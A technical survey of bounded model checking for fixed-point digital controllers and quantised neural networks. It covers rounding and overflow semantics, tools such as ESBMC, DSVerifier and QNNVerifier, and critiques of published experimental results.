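# Bounded model checking of quantised neural networks: finding the errors that fixed-point arithmetic introduces

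## Fixed-point numbers, quantised networks and bounded model checking

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from example data. Engineers usually train and test it in floating-point arithmetic, where each number has its own exponent, so relative precision stays roughly the same whatever the number's size. Many devices that run the network instead use fixed-point or integer arithmetic with far fewer bits. Rounding errors are then larger, sums can exceed the largest number a register can hold, and the device's output may differ from that of the network its designers tested. Bounded model checking, a technique from hardware and software verification, can search for such faults. It turns a program and a required property into one logical formula, and a solver then determines whether any input breaks the property within a fixed number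 of steps. Engineers have applied it to digital filters and controllers since the early 2010s. By then researchers were already using solvers on neural networks, but they treated the networks as functions on the real numbers. Exact checks of networks quantised to several bits date from about 2020.

### Fixed-point formats

A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed scale. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) defines the format ⟨k,l⟩, in which k bits hold the sign and the integer part, and l bits hold the fraction. The hardware stores a signed integer of k + l bits in two's complement, the usual binary code in which the top bit counts as negative. Dividing that integer by 2^l gives its fixed-point value. The format covers −2^(k−1) to 2^(k−1) − 2^(−l) in equal steps of 2^(−l).

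Their example is 3.25 in ⟨5,3⟩. Multiplying by 2³ gives 26, which is 00011010 in eight bits, and placing the binary point before the last three bits gives 00011.010. For −3.25 the stored integer is −26, which is 11100110 in eight bits, or 11100.110 with the binary point. The leading bit is worth −16, the next two add 8 and 4, and the fraction adds 0.75. The format covers −16 to 15.875 in uniform steps of 0.125, so a weight of 0.05 rounds to zero.

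Authors differ on whether k includes the sign bit. Including it halves the range, so a network that fits under one convention can overflow under the other. *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* lists the sign separately, as ⟨s,i,p⟩, so five integer bits reach almost to 32 rather than 16. Some authors use both conventions in the same paper. Sena and colleagues remark that ⟨2,2⟩ cannot represent values above 3.75, which is right if the sign bit is extra, but the limit is 1.75 by their own definition. Baranowski, He and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, avoid the ambiguity by giving the total width and the number of fractional bits. In what follows, k always includes the sign bit.

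### Rounding and overflow

Adding two numbers of the same format needs no rounding, because both are whole multiples of the same step. Multiplication usually does need rounding. For example, 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.140625, which needs six fractional bits, but ⟨5,3⟩ has only three. Three rounding modes matter here, and the two values below together distinguish them.

| Rounding mode | Rule | 2.7 in ⟨5,3⟩ | −2.7 in ⟨5,3⟩ |
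|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest | take the closest representable number | 2.75 | −2.75 |
| Toward zero | take the closest one that is no larger in magnitude | 2.625 | −2.625 |
| Down | take the largest one that is not above the value | 2.625 | −2.75 |

Rounding to nearest gives an error of at most half a step, 2^(−l−1), whereas the other two modes can be off by almost a whole step. Rounding to nearest also needs a rule for ties. Rounding ties upward is simple to implement because the hardware only has to inspect the highest bit it discards.

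Authors use "truncation" for both rounding toward zero and rounding down. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) describes its networks as rounding toward zero, but its formula uses an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down. For a stored sum of −21 and a shift of three bits, the exact quotient is −2.625. Rounding toward zero gives −2, while the shift gives −3. If the next operation adds 3 and replaces negative results with zero, the output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An exact check therefore has to use the rounding that the hardware performs, even if the accompanying text describes it differently.

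Overflow occurs when a result falls outside the format's range, and there are two usual treatments:

- Wrap-around keeps only the low-order bits: in ⟨5,3⟩, 15 + 2 becomes −15.
- Saturation holds the nearest end of the range: in ⟨5,3⟩, 15 + 2 becomes 15.875.

Saturation is safer for a single operation because it gives the closest representable answer. But as Baranowski and colleagues point out, wrap-around gives the right total in a long sum even when partial sums overflow, as long as the final total fits the format. For example, in 15 + 2 − 4, wrap-around turns the partial sum of 17 into −15, and subtracting 4 gives −19, which wraps back to the correct 13. Saturation caps the partial sum at 15.875 and ends at 11.875. Unlike saturating addition, wrap-around addition also gives the same total in any order.

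Rounding can cause an overflow. Baranowski and colleagues round first and then handle overflow, as typical implementations do. In ⟨5,3⟩, 15.95 rounds to 16, which is just above the top of the range, and then wraps around to −16.

### What quantisation does to a network

A feed-forward network passes numbers through successive layers of neurons, in one direction only. Each neuron multiplies the values x_j from the previous layer by its weights w_j, adds the products and a constant b called the bias, and applies an activation function. The commonest choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, so that the neuron's output is

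y = max(0, b + Σ_j w_j x_j).

A classifier has one output for each class, and its decision is the class with the largest output.

Quantisation after training keeps this structure and replaces the numbers. In *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers*, Novac, Boukli Hacene and colleagues (2021) find the largest absolute value in a group of numbers, reserve enough integer bits for it, and use the rest of the word for the fraction. For example, if the word has 8 bits and the largest weight is 3.2, one bit goes to the sign, two to the integer part and five to the fraction. The weight becomes 102/32, or 3.1875.

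The arithmetic also changes. The device multiplies integers and adds the products in a wider register, the accumulator. It then shifts the total back to the working format and discards the surplus bits. So the network loses precision once when the engineer converts the weights and again at each layer every time it runs. Engineers can train with simulated rounding so that the weights adapt to it, but the deployed arithmetic still rounds.

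Sena and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. Their network computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), and its output must not fall below 2.7. At the input (0.749, 0.498) the exact output is 2.745, which is safe, but with six fractional bits they obtain about 2.69, which violates the property. The weights are whole numbers, so the error comes entirely from rounding the inputs down to 47/64 and 31/64, which gives an output of 172/64. Rounding to nearest would have given inputs of 48/64 and 32/64 and a safe output of 2.75, so whether the property holds depends on the rounding mode as well as the number of bits.

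Small devices use quantised networks because their memory and speed are limited. Novac and colleagues describe microcontrollers that run at 8 to 80 MHz, often with less than one mebibyte of memory. Eight-bit weights take a quarter of the space of 32-bit ones, and on a chip without a floating-point unit every floating-point operation needs a slow software routine. Some quantised networks do not strictly fit the ⟨k,l⟩ format. For example, TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, a widely used toolkit, stores 8-bit integers with a scale that need not be a power of two, so rescaling takes a multiplication as well as a shift. Its arithmetic still rounds and has a limited range, though the details differ somewhat.

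### Solvers and bounded model checking

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a formula with unknowns and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The theory defines what the symbols mean, and the answer can depend on it. For example, x + 1 < x has no solution over the integers, but it has one over signed 8-bit vectors with wrap-around, x = 127, because 127 + 1 is then −128. Giacobbe and colleagues chose the theory of bit-vectors for quantised networks because its shifts, additions and overflows are those of the hardware.

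Bounded model checking puts such a solver to work on a program. A state is a snapshot of all the program's variables. Some states are possible starting points, a transition relation determines which state may follow which, and a property φ separates acceptable states from faulty ones. The checker unrolls the program for k steps and builds the formula that Bessa, Abreu and colleagues (2014), in *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers*, use for digital controllers:

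ψ_k = I(s_0) ∧ ⋁_{i≤k} ( ⋀_{j=0}^{i−1} γ(s_j, s_{j+1}) ∧ ¬φ(s_i) )

The formula ψ_k is true when s_0 is an allowed starting state and, for some i no greater than k, a chain of i permitted steps leads from s_0 to a state s_i in which the property fails. I is true of the starting states, γ is the transition relation, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the large ⋁ and ⋀ mean "or" and "and" over a range of cases. If the solver finds values that satisfy ψ_k, they form a counterexample, which is a concrete run, with its inputs, that an engineer can replay.

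In a toy program, an 8-bit signed register starts at 100, and each step adds any integer from 0 to 10. The property to check is that the register never goes negative. For k = 2 the formula is unsatisfiable, because the register reaches 120 at most. For k = 3 the solver can pick 10 each time, and the third addition wraps the register from 120 to −126. Only 10 of the 1,331 possible input sequences of length three cause the fault, so a handful of random tests would probably miss it.

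"Unsatisfiable" therefore means that no violation exists within k steps, but one could still occur at step k + 1 or later. This is a serious restriction for a controller that runs in a loop for years. A feed-forward network finishes after a fixed number of operations, so a large enough bound covers its entire execution.

The query for a network f usually has the form "for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds" (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). The solver looks for an x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) violates Q. In the most studied case, robustness, P confines x to a small neighbourhood of a given input and Q requires the decision to stay the same.

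### Sound and complete, and of what

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. An unsound verifier can pass a faulty network, and an incomplete one can fail to pass a correct network.

Papers also use these words differently. Suppose an algorithm searches for attacks, which are inputs altered slightly to change the network's decision, and answers "robust" when it finds none. Szász and colleagues call it complete but unsound, provided that it runs the deployed code, because it never rejects a robust network but may accept a fragile one. Giacobbe and colleagues apply the words to the attacks instead, so they call this kind of search sound but incomplete, because every attack it reports is real but it may miss others. Below, both words have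 the meaning that Szász and colleagues give them.

With an exact model and enough time, a bounded model checker is sound and complete for the claim "no violation within k steps". It is unsound to conclude from that result that a program that runs for more than k steps never has a violation.

A verifier is also sound only with respect to the function it models. Most network verifiers model the network as a function on the real numbers, which no computer evaluates exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). Over the reals it never decreases, but in 32-bit floating point the input 15 gives 0.9375 and the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A correct proof that SoftSign never decreases over the reals therefore does not hold for the code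 that computes it.

The gap is hard to close for floating-point networks because the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which parallel hardware may vary from run to run. In fixed-point arithmetic, the order makes no difference if additions wrap around or the accumulator is wide enough never to overflow, so there is one definite function to check. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to obtain verification results that hold for the deployed network.

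### Four kinds of check

People use "checking a network" to mean four different procedures, which differ in the arithmetic and the inputs they cover. The reference network in the table is the floating-point network that the engineer quantised.

| Check | What it examines | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point testing | the reference network | chosen ones, including those that attack algorithms find |
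| Fixed-point testing | the quantised network | chosen ones, including those that attack algorithms find |
| Real-number verification | the network as a mathematical function, without rounding | every input in a stated region |
| Bit-exact checking | the quantised network, with each rounding, shift and overflow as the device performs it | every representable input in a stated region |

Testing in floating point cannot reveal a fault that exists only in the fixed-point version. Bessa and colleagues raised this problem in control engineering, where most simulation tools, including MATLAB, computed in floating point and so did not account for problems that would arise on the controller's processor.

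Testing the fixed-point network removes that blind spot, but covers only the inputs tested. Mahapackialakshmi and Jaffino (2026), in *Feature-aware attention convolutional neural network for efficient pulmonary fibrosis classification*, designed a classifier of lung scans for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. They chose the fixed-point formats from the ranges of values they observed on their test images, and compared the simulated circuit's classifications with those of the software model. This is sensible engineering, but a different scan could still produce an intermediate value outside the range of its format. Testing every possible input is impractical even for small images. If each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit may change by one grey level either way, there are up to 3^784 variants, about 10^374.

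Real-number verification covers every input in such a neighbourhood, but it checks the real-valued network instead of the quantised one that the device runs. Giacobbe and colleagues show that it can miss a violation, when the real-valued network is robust but the quantised one is not, or raise a false alarm, when the reverse is true.

Bit-exact checking uses the quantised network's own arithmetic and covers all inputs, whereas floating-point testing covers only a sample. Either difference may explain why checking finds a fault that the floating-point tests missed. If the fault also appears when the reference network runs on the same input, the tests had merely not tried that input. If it appears only in the quantised network, the arithmetic is responsible, and floating-point testing could not have found it however many inputs the tester tried. A good set of fixed-point tests might still have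 caught it.

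## How bounded model checking finds arithmetic errors in digital controllers

A digital filter turns one sequence of numbers into another, for example to remove hiss from a recording. A digital controller works the same way on measurements from a machine: at each tick of a clock it reads an error signal and computes the next command for a motor or a valve. Both usually follow a difference equation, which makes each new output a weighted sum of recent inputs and earlier outputs:

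y(n) = −Σ_{k=1}^{N} a_k y(n−k) + Σ_{k=0}^{M} b_k x(n−k)

Here x(n) and y(n) are the input and output at step n, and the engineer chooses the coefficients a_k and b_k. The a_k terms feed earlier outputs back into the calculation, so a rounding error in one output affects later ones and can persist or grow.

### From the equation to a formula

In *Verifying Fixed-Point Digital Filters using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking*, Abreu, Cordeiro and Filho (2013) start from a finished filter design. They estimate how large the output can become for a given range of inputs, choose a fixed-point format to match, and write a C program that computes the difference equation in that format. Every input, coefficient and intermediate result passes through a quantiser, a function that rounds the value to the nearest representable number. The quantiser also contains an assertion, a condition that must hold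 whenever execution reaches it. The assertion requires the result of each addition and multiplication to lie within the format's range.

The program lets each input x(n) take any value in the stated range, say from −1 to 1. ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C and C++ programs, then unrolls the loop for a chosen number of samples and passes it to an SMT solver as a bit-vector formula. If the solver finds inputs that violate an assertion, the engineer adds bits and runs the check again. Bessa and colleagues applied the same procedure to controllers a year later.

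An overflow assertion after every addition suits hardware that saturates. It is too strict for hardware that wraps around, because a partial sum may overflow without making the total wrong. *A Bit Too Precise?*, by Cox, Sankaranarayanan and Chang, therefore gives the partial sums extra bits in the wrap-around case and tests only the final result. Some of the overflows in the Abreu and Bessa experiments may be harmless on a processor that wraps around.

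### An overflow at the sixth sample

Abreu and colleagues illustrate the method with the filter y(n) = 0.5·y(n−1) + x(n) and inputs between −1 and 1. In theory, the output stays between −2 and 2, so an engineer might well choose the format ⟨2,4⟩, which covers −2 to 1.9375 in steps of 1/16. In units of 1/16, the format's range is −32 to 31 and an input of 1 is 16. If x is 1 at every step, the output changes as follows.

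| Step | Exact output | Stored sixteenths, rounding half up | Stored sixteenths, truncating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 1.96875 | 32, an overflow | 31 |

At the sixth step, halving 31 gives 15.5, which is rounded half up to 16. Adding the new input brings the total to 32, one more than the format can hold. No other input sequence raises the output faster, so a check with a bound of five steps correctly finds no violation, and a check with a bound of six finds one.

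Truncation permanently removes this overflow. If the stored output lies between −32 and 31, half of it, truncated, lies between −16 and 15, and adding an input between −16 and 16 gives a number between −32 and 31 again. This is an argument by induction, which a checker can automate. Chaves, Bessa and colleagues use a version called k-induction in *DSVerifier-Aided Verification Applied to Attitude Control Software in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. The checker assumes that the property has held for k consecutive steps and checks whether it can fail at the next one. If it cannot, and an ordinary bounded check finds no violation in the first k steps, the property always holds.

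Such proofs are not always feasible. Cox and colleagues tried three unbounded methods on 12 filters. The unbounded methods found no overflow that bounded search had missed, and they proved correct only those filters that a bounded method had also searched to the full depth of 16 steps. Where bounded search failed early, the unbounded methods tended to fail too.

### Limit cycles

When the input of a stable filter falls to zero, its output should decay to zero, but in fixed-point arithmetic it may not. Suppose the example filter's output is 0.125, or two sixteenths, when the input stops. The next output is one sixteenth. Half of one sixteenth rounds back up to one sixteenth, so the output stays at 0.0625 indefinitely. This is a limit cycle, in this case a constant one. Limit cycles depend on feedback, so a feed-forward network cannot have them.

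To search for limit cycles, Abreu and colleagues let the quantiser wrap around on overflow instead of reporting it. They fix the input at zero, leave the past outputs free, and assert that the sequence of outputs does not repeat. Cox and colleagues compare the contents of the feedback registers with their contents some steps later. If the two match and the output is not zero, the filter will repeat the cycle forever, because with zero input only those registers determine what it does next. The checker can therefore prove that a limit cycle exists by unrolling only enough steps to cover one repetition.

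The rounding mode determines which cycles exist. Truncation toward zero lets the example filter decay to zero. Rounding down does the same for positive outputs, but negative outputs stop at −0.0625, because half of that is −0.03125, which rounds back down to −0.0625. Abreu and colleagues report a second cycle, in the filter y(n) = −0.5·y(n−1) + x(n), whose output alternates between −0.0625 and 0.0625. This cycle requires ties to round away from zero. If ties round upward, −0.03125 becomes 0 and the oscillation stops.

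A constant error of one quantisation step rarely matters, but limit cycles can be much larger. Cox and colleagues found them in 10 of their 12 filters by unrolling only two steps, in a median time of 0.35 seconds. Some cycles changed the output by one or two of the lowest bits, while others swung it from nearly the largest value to nearly the smallest. Bessa and colleagues warn that such oscillations can damage the equipment in a mechanical system.

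Abreu and colleagues ran both checks on 12 filters of their own, with a one-hour limit for each check. ESBMC found overflows in five filters and limit cycles in five, and it ran out of time on two filters for each property. Most of the bounds were only six to ten samples. Even so, ESBMC ran out of time on both properties for one fourth-order filter with eight-bit numbers.

### The ball-and-beam controllers

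Bessa and colleagues designed six controllers, A to F, for a laboratory apparatus in which a motor tilts a beam to roll a ball to a chosen position and hold it there. They varied the format, the input range and an external gain to produce 12 configurations, and programmed each in three realisations, which are different ways of organising the same computation. Direct form I stores past inputs and outputs, direct form II stores one sequence of intermediate values, and transposed direct form II stores partial sums. All three give the same output in exact arithmetic, but they round and overflow at different places in fixed-point arithmetic.

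| Property and realisation | Fault found | No fault within the bound | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow, direct form I | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Overflow, direct form II | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Overflow, transposed direct form II | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Limit cycle, direct form I | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Limit cycle, direct form II | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Limit cycle, transposed direct form II | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The number of integer bits affected overflow far more than the realisation did. All 24 runs with two integer bits overflowed. Of the 12 runs with three or four, nine passed, two reached the one-hour limit and one failed.

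The authors use that one failure as their main example. Controller C runs in the fixed-point format ⟨4,11⟩, whose largest number is just below 8, and its inputs lie between −6 and 6. The solver found the input sequence 6, 5.999, −5.999, 6, 5.9995, which produces the outputs 0.6, −1.6801, 2.5025, −4.3369 and 12.1032. The last output is far outside the format's range. The authors note that a simulation may miss this defect unless the tester already knows the input sequence.

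The example is weaker than it looks. The paper's discussion attributes the overflow to direct form I, but in the results direct form I timed out and direct form II failed. The printed coefficients also do not reproduce the outputs, giving about 0.09 at the second step instead of −1.6801. With those coefficients, an overflow in direct form II is easy to find by testing, without a solver. A constant input of 6 causes one, because at the second step the filter multiplies a stored 6 by 1.97.

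Most of the other overflows could also have been predicted. In 12 of the 25 failing runs, the permitted inputs went outside the format's range, though in three of these only the endpoint did. Configurations 7 and 11, for instance, allow inputs up to 4 in ⟨2,13⟩, whose largest value is just below 2. In nine more runs, judging by the printed values, at least one coefficient does not fit. In the other four, the inputs and coefficients fit but the arithmetic still overflowed. Because controllers C to F never passed an overflow check, Bessa and colleagues conclude that high-order controllers should use other structures, such as chains of smaller filters. That may be good advice, but these results are weak evidence for it because the formats were so narrow.

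The limit-cycle results are more useful to a designer. Controllers A and B had limit cycles in transposed direct form II in every format tried, but none within the bound in the other two forms, so changing the realisation alone would avoid the fault. However, the authors list one run of controller E in direct form I as a pass, even though they plot a limit cycle for that same run, starting from four past outputs of 2.

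### Which properties need unrolling

Some properties, mainly stability, depend only on the coefficients, so checking them doesn't require unrolling. A linear filter is stable if its poles, the roots of the polynomial z^N + a_1 z^(N−1) + … + a_N, all have absolute value below 1. Rounding the coefficients moves the roots, so Bessa and colleagues round the coefficients first, then arrange them in a matrix whose eigenvalues are the roots and compute those eigenvalues with a numerical library. There are no inputs to search over, and each check takes less than a second.

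*Verifying Digital Systems with MATLAB* (Chaves, Bessa and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controller C, whose polynomial is z³ − 1.97z² + 1.033z − 0.0607. In ⟨2,13⟩ the poles are about 0.963, 0.940 and 0.067, so the controller is stable. In ⟨12,3⟩, where the step is 1/8, rounding down changes the polynomial to z³ − 2z² + z − 0.125. One root is then 1.309, so the output grows without limit. Both formats use 15 bits, but the second uses nearly all of them for a range that this polynomial does not need.

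A controller can also be stable on its own but unstable when connected to the machine it controls, called the plant. Controller C has two zeros at 1, meaning that the polynomial with coefficients b_k has a double root there. These zeros are supposed to cancel two poles of the ball and beam at the same point. Rounding moves the zeros away from 1, so they no longer cancel the poles, and ESBMC reports that the closed loop is unstable. Bessa and colleagues had obtained an acceptable response when they simulated the loop with exact coefficients in Simulink, MATLAB's simulation tool.

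Ismail, Bessa and colleagues combined these checks in *DSVerifier*, a tool that generates the C program from a short description of the controller and its format. It initially covered overflow, limit cycles, stability, timing and minimum phase, which requires both the zeros and the poles to have absolute value below 1. Later versions added more properties and a second model checker, CBMC.

| Property | What the tool examines | Method |
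|---|---|---|
| Overflow | whether a value leaves the format's range | unrolling for k steps |
| Limit cycle | whether the output repeats under constant input instead of settling as it should | unrolling for k steps |
| Quantisation error | whether the output strays further than a set tolerance | unrolling for k steps |
| Stability | the poles after rounding | eigenvalues or roots |
| Minimum phase | the zeros after rounding | roots |
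| Controllability and observability | whether inputs can steer, and outputs reveal, every internal state | rank of a matrix built from rounded coefficients |
| Timing | whether one step finishes before the next sample arrives | counting processor cycles |

The eigenvalue check accounts for rounding in the coefficients but not in the values the filter computes as it runs. The example filter has a pole at exactly 0.5, which ⟨2,4⟩ represents without error, so it passes the stability check, but it still sticks at 0.0625.

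Monteiro (2016), in *Bounded Model Checking of State-Space Digital Systems*, extended DSVerifier to controllers in state-space form. These keep a vector of internal states x, update it as x(n+1) = Ax(n) + Bu(n), and compute the output as y(n) = Cx(n) + Du(n), where u is the input and A, B, C and D are matrices. Monteiro checked 25 systems from the literature for quantisation error, stability, controllability and observability at 8, 16 and 32 bits. The 300 checks took about seven hours. All 25 systems were stable, controllable and observable as designed, but some lost these properties after rounding, more often at lower precision. Controllability and observability were the least sensitive. Monteiro calls all the checks sound and complete, but for quantisation error this can be true only within k steps, as the toolbox authors acknowledge.

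### Replaying a counterexample

A model checker is a large program, and its model of the arithmetic may be wrong. *DSValidator* (Chaves, Bessa and colleagues, 2016) presents a MATLAB tool that tests each reported fault independently. The tool reads the coefficients, format, realisation, initial state and inputs from the counterexample, simulates the controller with the same rounding and overflow, and compares its output with the output DSVerifier reported. To confirm a fault, the simulation must reproduce the overflow, or a limit cycle with the same amplitude and period. For stability and minimum phase, the tool recomputes the roots.

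The evaluation covered 11 controllers from a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Each controller was checked in three formats and three realisations, which made 99 checks per property. DSVerifier produced 159 counterexamples, and DSValidator reproduced 158 of them in less than a second in total. The exception was a limit cycle in direct form II, where DSVerifier computed the wrong output because it did not account for overflow in the intermediate operations. Its developers then corrected the error.

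Replaying counterexamples can expose false alarms in this way, but it cannot reveal faults that the checker missed, because those faults have no counterexample to replay. DSValidator partly addresses this limitation for limit cycles with a separate exhaustive algorithm that can confirm their absence.

### Later work on fixed-point controllers

Several groups have since checked the whole system rather than the controller alone. In *Formal Non-Fragile Stability Verification of Digital Control Systems with Uncertainty*, Bessa, Ismail and colleagues check stability when the engineer knows the plant only approximately. *Verifying fragility in digital systems with uncertainties* describes version 2.0 of DSVerifier, which also looks for limit cycles and output errors in the closed loop. The drone study by Chaves and colleagues allows any constant input in the limit-cycle search, where earlier versions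 allowed only zero. This matters for a drone that holds a steady tilt.

Abate et al. use bounded model checking to construct controllers. Their method proposes a controller and checks it in bit-exact fixed-point arithmetic, unrolling up to a completeness threshold. If no error appears within that number of steps, none will appear in a longer run. Simić, Bemporad and colleagues (2022) check whether the numerical error can exceed a given size by transforming the program so that it reaches a certain state only if the error does. They tested the method on a complex industrial program.

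Proof assistants are an alternative to bounded model checking. In these programs, a person builds a proof and the computer checks every step. *Formal verification of a controller implementation in fixed-point arithmetic* (2021) uses one to guarantee that control functions given by polynomials never overflow. The guarantee holds for any number of steps, but someone has to construct the proof. By 2025, neural network researchers were also citing the work on controllers. Manino and colleagues, who verify the code of floating-point networks, cite an earlier paper on automated controller synthesis.

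### Would simulation have missed these faults?

It is doubtful that all the evidence supports the claim by Bessa and colleagues that their method is better than simulation at finding errors. Abreu and colleagues concede that a constant input of 1 would reveal the overflow in their example. Even a floating-point simulation with that input would reveal it if the tester compared the output with the limits of the format, because the exact sixth output, 1.96875, is too large. Of the 159 quadrotor counterexamples, 108 concern stability or minimum phase, and ordinary software can find those by rounding the coefficients and computing the roots. Controller D, the only one to fail the stability check by itself, had already failed to settle in the Simulink runs.

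Random testing rarely triggers an overflow, even on the small filter. The filter has 33 possible inputs at each step, which gives about 1.29 billion sequences of six samples. Only 166 of them overflow when the filter starts from zero. A tester who draws sequences at random would need almost eight million attempts on average, though one who thinks of trying the largest input needs a single run.

Cox and colleagues provide the best evidence that simulation can miss overflows that solvers find. They ran each of their 12 filters for five minutes in a fixed-point simulator, with random inputs and with long stretches of the largest and smallest values. Each filter received between two and five million inputs, and no filter overflowed. Solvers then found overflows in several of the same filters.

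One was a low-pass filter in ⟨2,5⟩ with inputs between −1.6 and 1.6. Testing it for 15 minutes with about ten million inputs, either uniformly random or a random mixture of the two extremes, had produced no fault. The solver found a sequence of five samples that causes an overflow, spending less than a second on each unrolling. Slight changes to that sequence prevent the overflow. In exact arithmetic this filter's output stays within about 1.92, and the format can represent values up to almost 1.97, so only rounding can make it overflow, and a floating-point simulation could not have shown the fault with any inputs.

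Cox and colleagues also tried an analysis that needed less computation, replacing each exact rounding with an interval certain to contain the error. Both versions of this method raised false alarms on six of the 12 filters.

In the drone study, Chaves and colleagues compared bounded model checking with American Fuzzy Lop, a testing tool that mutates inputs and keeps those that make the program take new paths. The fuzzer found no violations within the time limit, while the model checker found many. The comparison comes from DSVerifier's own developers, and the fuzzer was probably at a disadvantage because a filter runs nearly the same instructions whatever numbers it receives, leaving few new paths to guide the search. Cox and colleagues likewise note that there are more sophisticated test generators than the simple ones they tried.

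A counterexample may also depend on inputs that cannot occur in practice. The solver can choose any value in the range at every step, whereas the signals in a real machine are related to one another. The ball-and-beam controllers take 100 samples a second, so the showcase sequence needs the error signal to swing from almost 6 to almost −6 and back within 20 milliseconds. A rolling ball is unlikely to produce that swing, though a faulty sensor might. Where the engineer can state how the signals are related, Cox and colleagues suggest adding those constraints to the formula.

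## How a quantised network becomes a formula

A feed-forward network finishes in one pass, so a single formula can describe its whole computation. The formula combines a condition on the inputs, an equation for each operation in the network, and the negation of the property.

Sena and colleagues derive the equations from C code, as the controller researchers did, while Giacobbe and colleagues derive them directly from the definition of a neuron, writing each neuron as a few operations on bit-vectors. Neither set of equations quite matches the integer arithmetic in common deployment software, so a proof about the equations may not hold for the network running on a device.

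### From a network to annotated C code

Sena and colleagues turn the trained network into single-threaded C code. They then replace each addition and multiplication with a call to a function that returns the result in the chosen format ⟨k,l⟩. They took these functions from Chaves and colleagues' work on controllers.

The inputs become free variables, each set by `nondet_float()`, which can return any floating-point number. An `assume` statement restricts the inputs to the region of interest, and an `assert` statement states the property to check. ESBMC searches for a run in which every assumption holds and the assertion fails. The fragment below does this for a single neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

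```c
float x1 = nondet_float(), x2 = nondet_float();
assume(x1 >= 0 && x1 <= 0.5);
assume(x2 >= 0.3 && x2 <= 1);

fxp_t a = fxp_mult(fxp_float_to_fxp(2), fxp_float_to_fxp(x1));
fxp_t b = fxp_mult(fxp_float_to_fxp(-3), fxp_float_to_fxp(x2));
fxp_t u = fxp_add(a, b);
fxp_t y = u < 0 ? 0 : u;

assert(y <= fxp_float_to_fxp(0.1));
```

In exact arithmetic the assertion holds, because the output is at most 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1. With six fractional bits it fails, because the conversion rounds the input x₂ = 0.3 from 19.2 sixty-fourths to 19. The output is then 64 − 57 = 7 sixty-fourths, or about 0.109. The assertion's limit of 0.1 is 6.4 sixty-fourths, so the program should store it as 6. If the conversion rounded it up to 7, the check would pass despite the fault. Sena and colleagues warn users to check how such constants round.

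For a classifier, the assertion compares outputs. In one example, a network in ⟨8,8⟩ reads a 5 × 5 image of the letter A. The assumptions let every pixel change by up to 80 grey levels, and the assertion requires the score for A to stay above the scores for the other four vowels. ESBMC finds an altered image that violates the assertion. The formula omits the final softmax layer, which usually turns the scores into probabilities, because softmax doesn't change which score is largest.

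ESBMC builds the formula by giving each assignment its own variable, so the program becomes a list of equations. The ReLU in the fragment becomes y = ite(u < 0, 0, u), where "ite" means "if-then-else". ESBMC then simplifies the equations, drops those that cannot affect the assertion, and passes the rest to a solver.

### Ranges that can hide a fault

The solver must consider two cases for every ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. To reduce the number of cases, Sena and colleagues use Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs without running them, to compute a range for each intermediate value. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂) from the same inputs. Its sum lies between 1.2 and 4.5, so the ReLU never changes it and the solver needs only one case. The ranges go into the program as extra `assume` statements. In the experiments, adding the ranges sped up the checks of properties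 that held, but not the searches that ended in a counterexample.

An assumption that is slightly too narrow can hide a fault. In exact arithmetic, the sum u in the fragment lies between −3 and 0.1. If the program assumed that range, ESBMC would exclude the run that breaks the property, in which u reaches 0.109. In their worked example, Sena and colleagues avoid this by running Frama-C after putting the fixed-point functions in place.

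*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that automates the workflow, with these two steps in the opposite order. Frama-C computes the ranges first, and the tool then substitutes the fixed-point arithmetic. The description mentions no margin for rounding. In deeper layers the ranges are often wide enough to absorb the rounding error anyway, but a "safe" verdict then depends on that extra width.

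QNNVerifier accepts networks from Keras, TensorFlow and other common formats, as well as C code. It requires the whole network to use one precision, so it has no wider accumulator, and `fxp_mult` rounds every product before the program adds it. In ⟨5,3⟩, for example, 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.140625 rounds to 0.125, and eight such products add up to 1, whereas a device that adds the exact products and rounds once gets 1.125.

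### Lookup tables for sigmoid and tanh

The ReLU is easy to express in a formula, but other common activation functions are not. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) involve exponentials, which bit-vectors cannot represent directly. Sena and colleagues replace these functions with tables of stored values.

They derive the table size from the steepness of the function. Suppose its slope is never more than λ on an interval of length L. If the table has N evenly spaced samples, neighbouring samples are L/(N − 1) apart, and the function changes by at most λL/(N − 1) between them. The table's error is therefore at most ε if

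N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε.

The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so keeping the error to at most 0.01 on the interval from −20 to 20 requires 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1001 samples. Beyond ±20 the curve is almost flat, so one sample on each side is enough.

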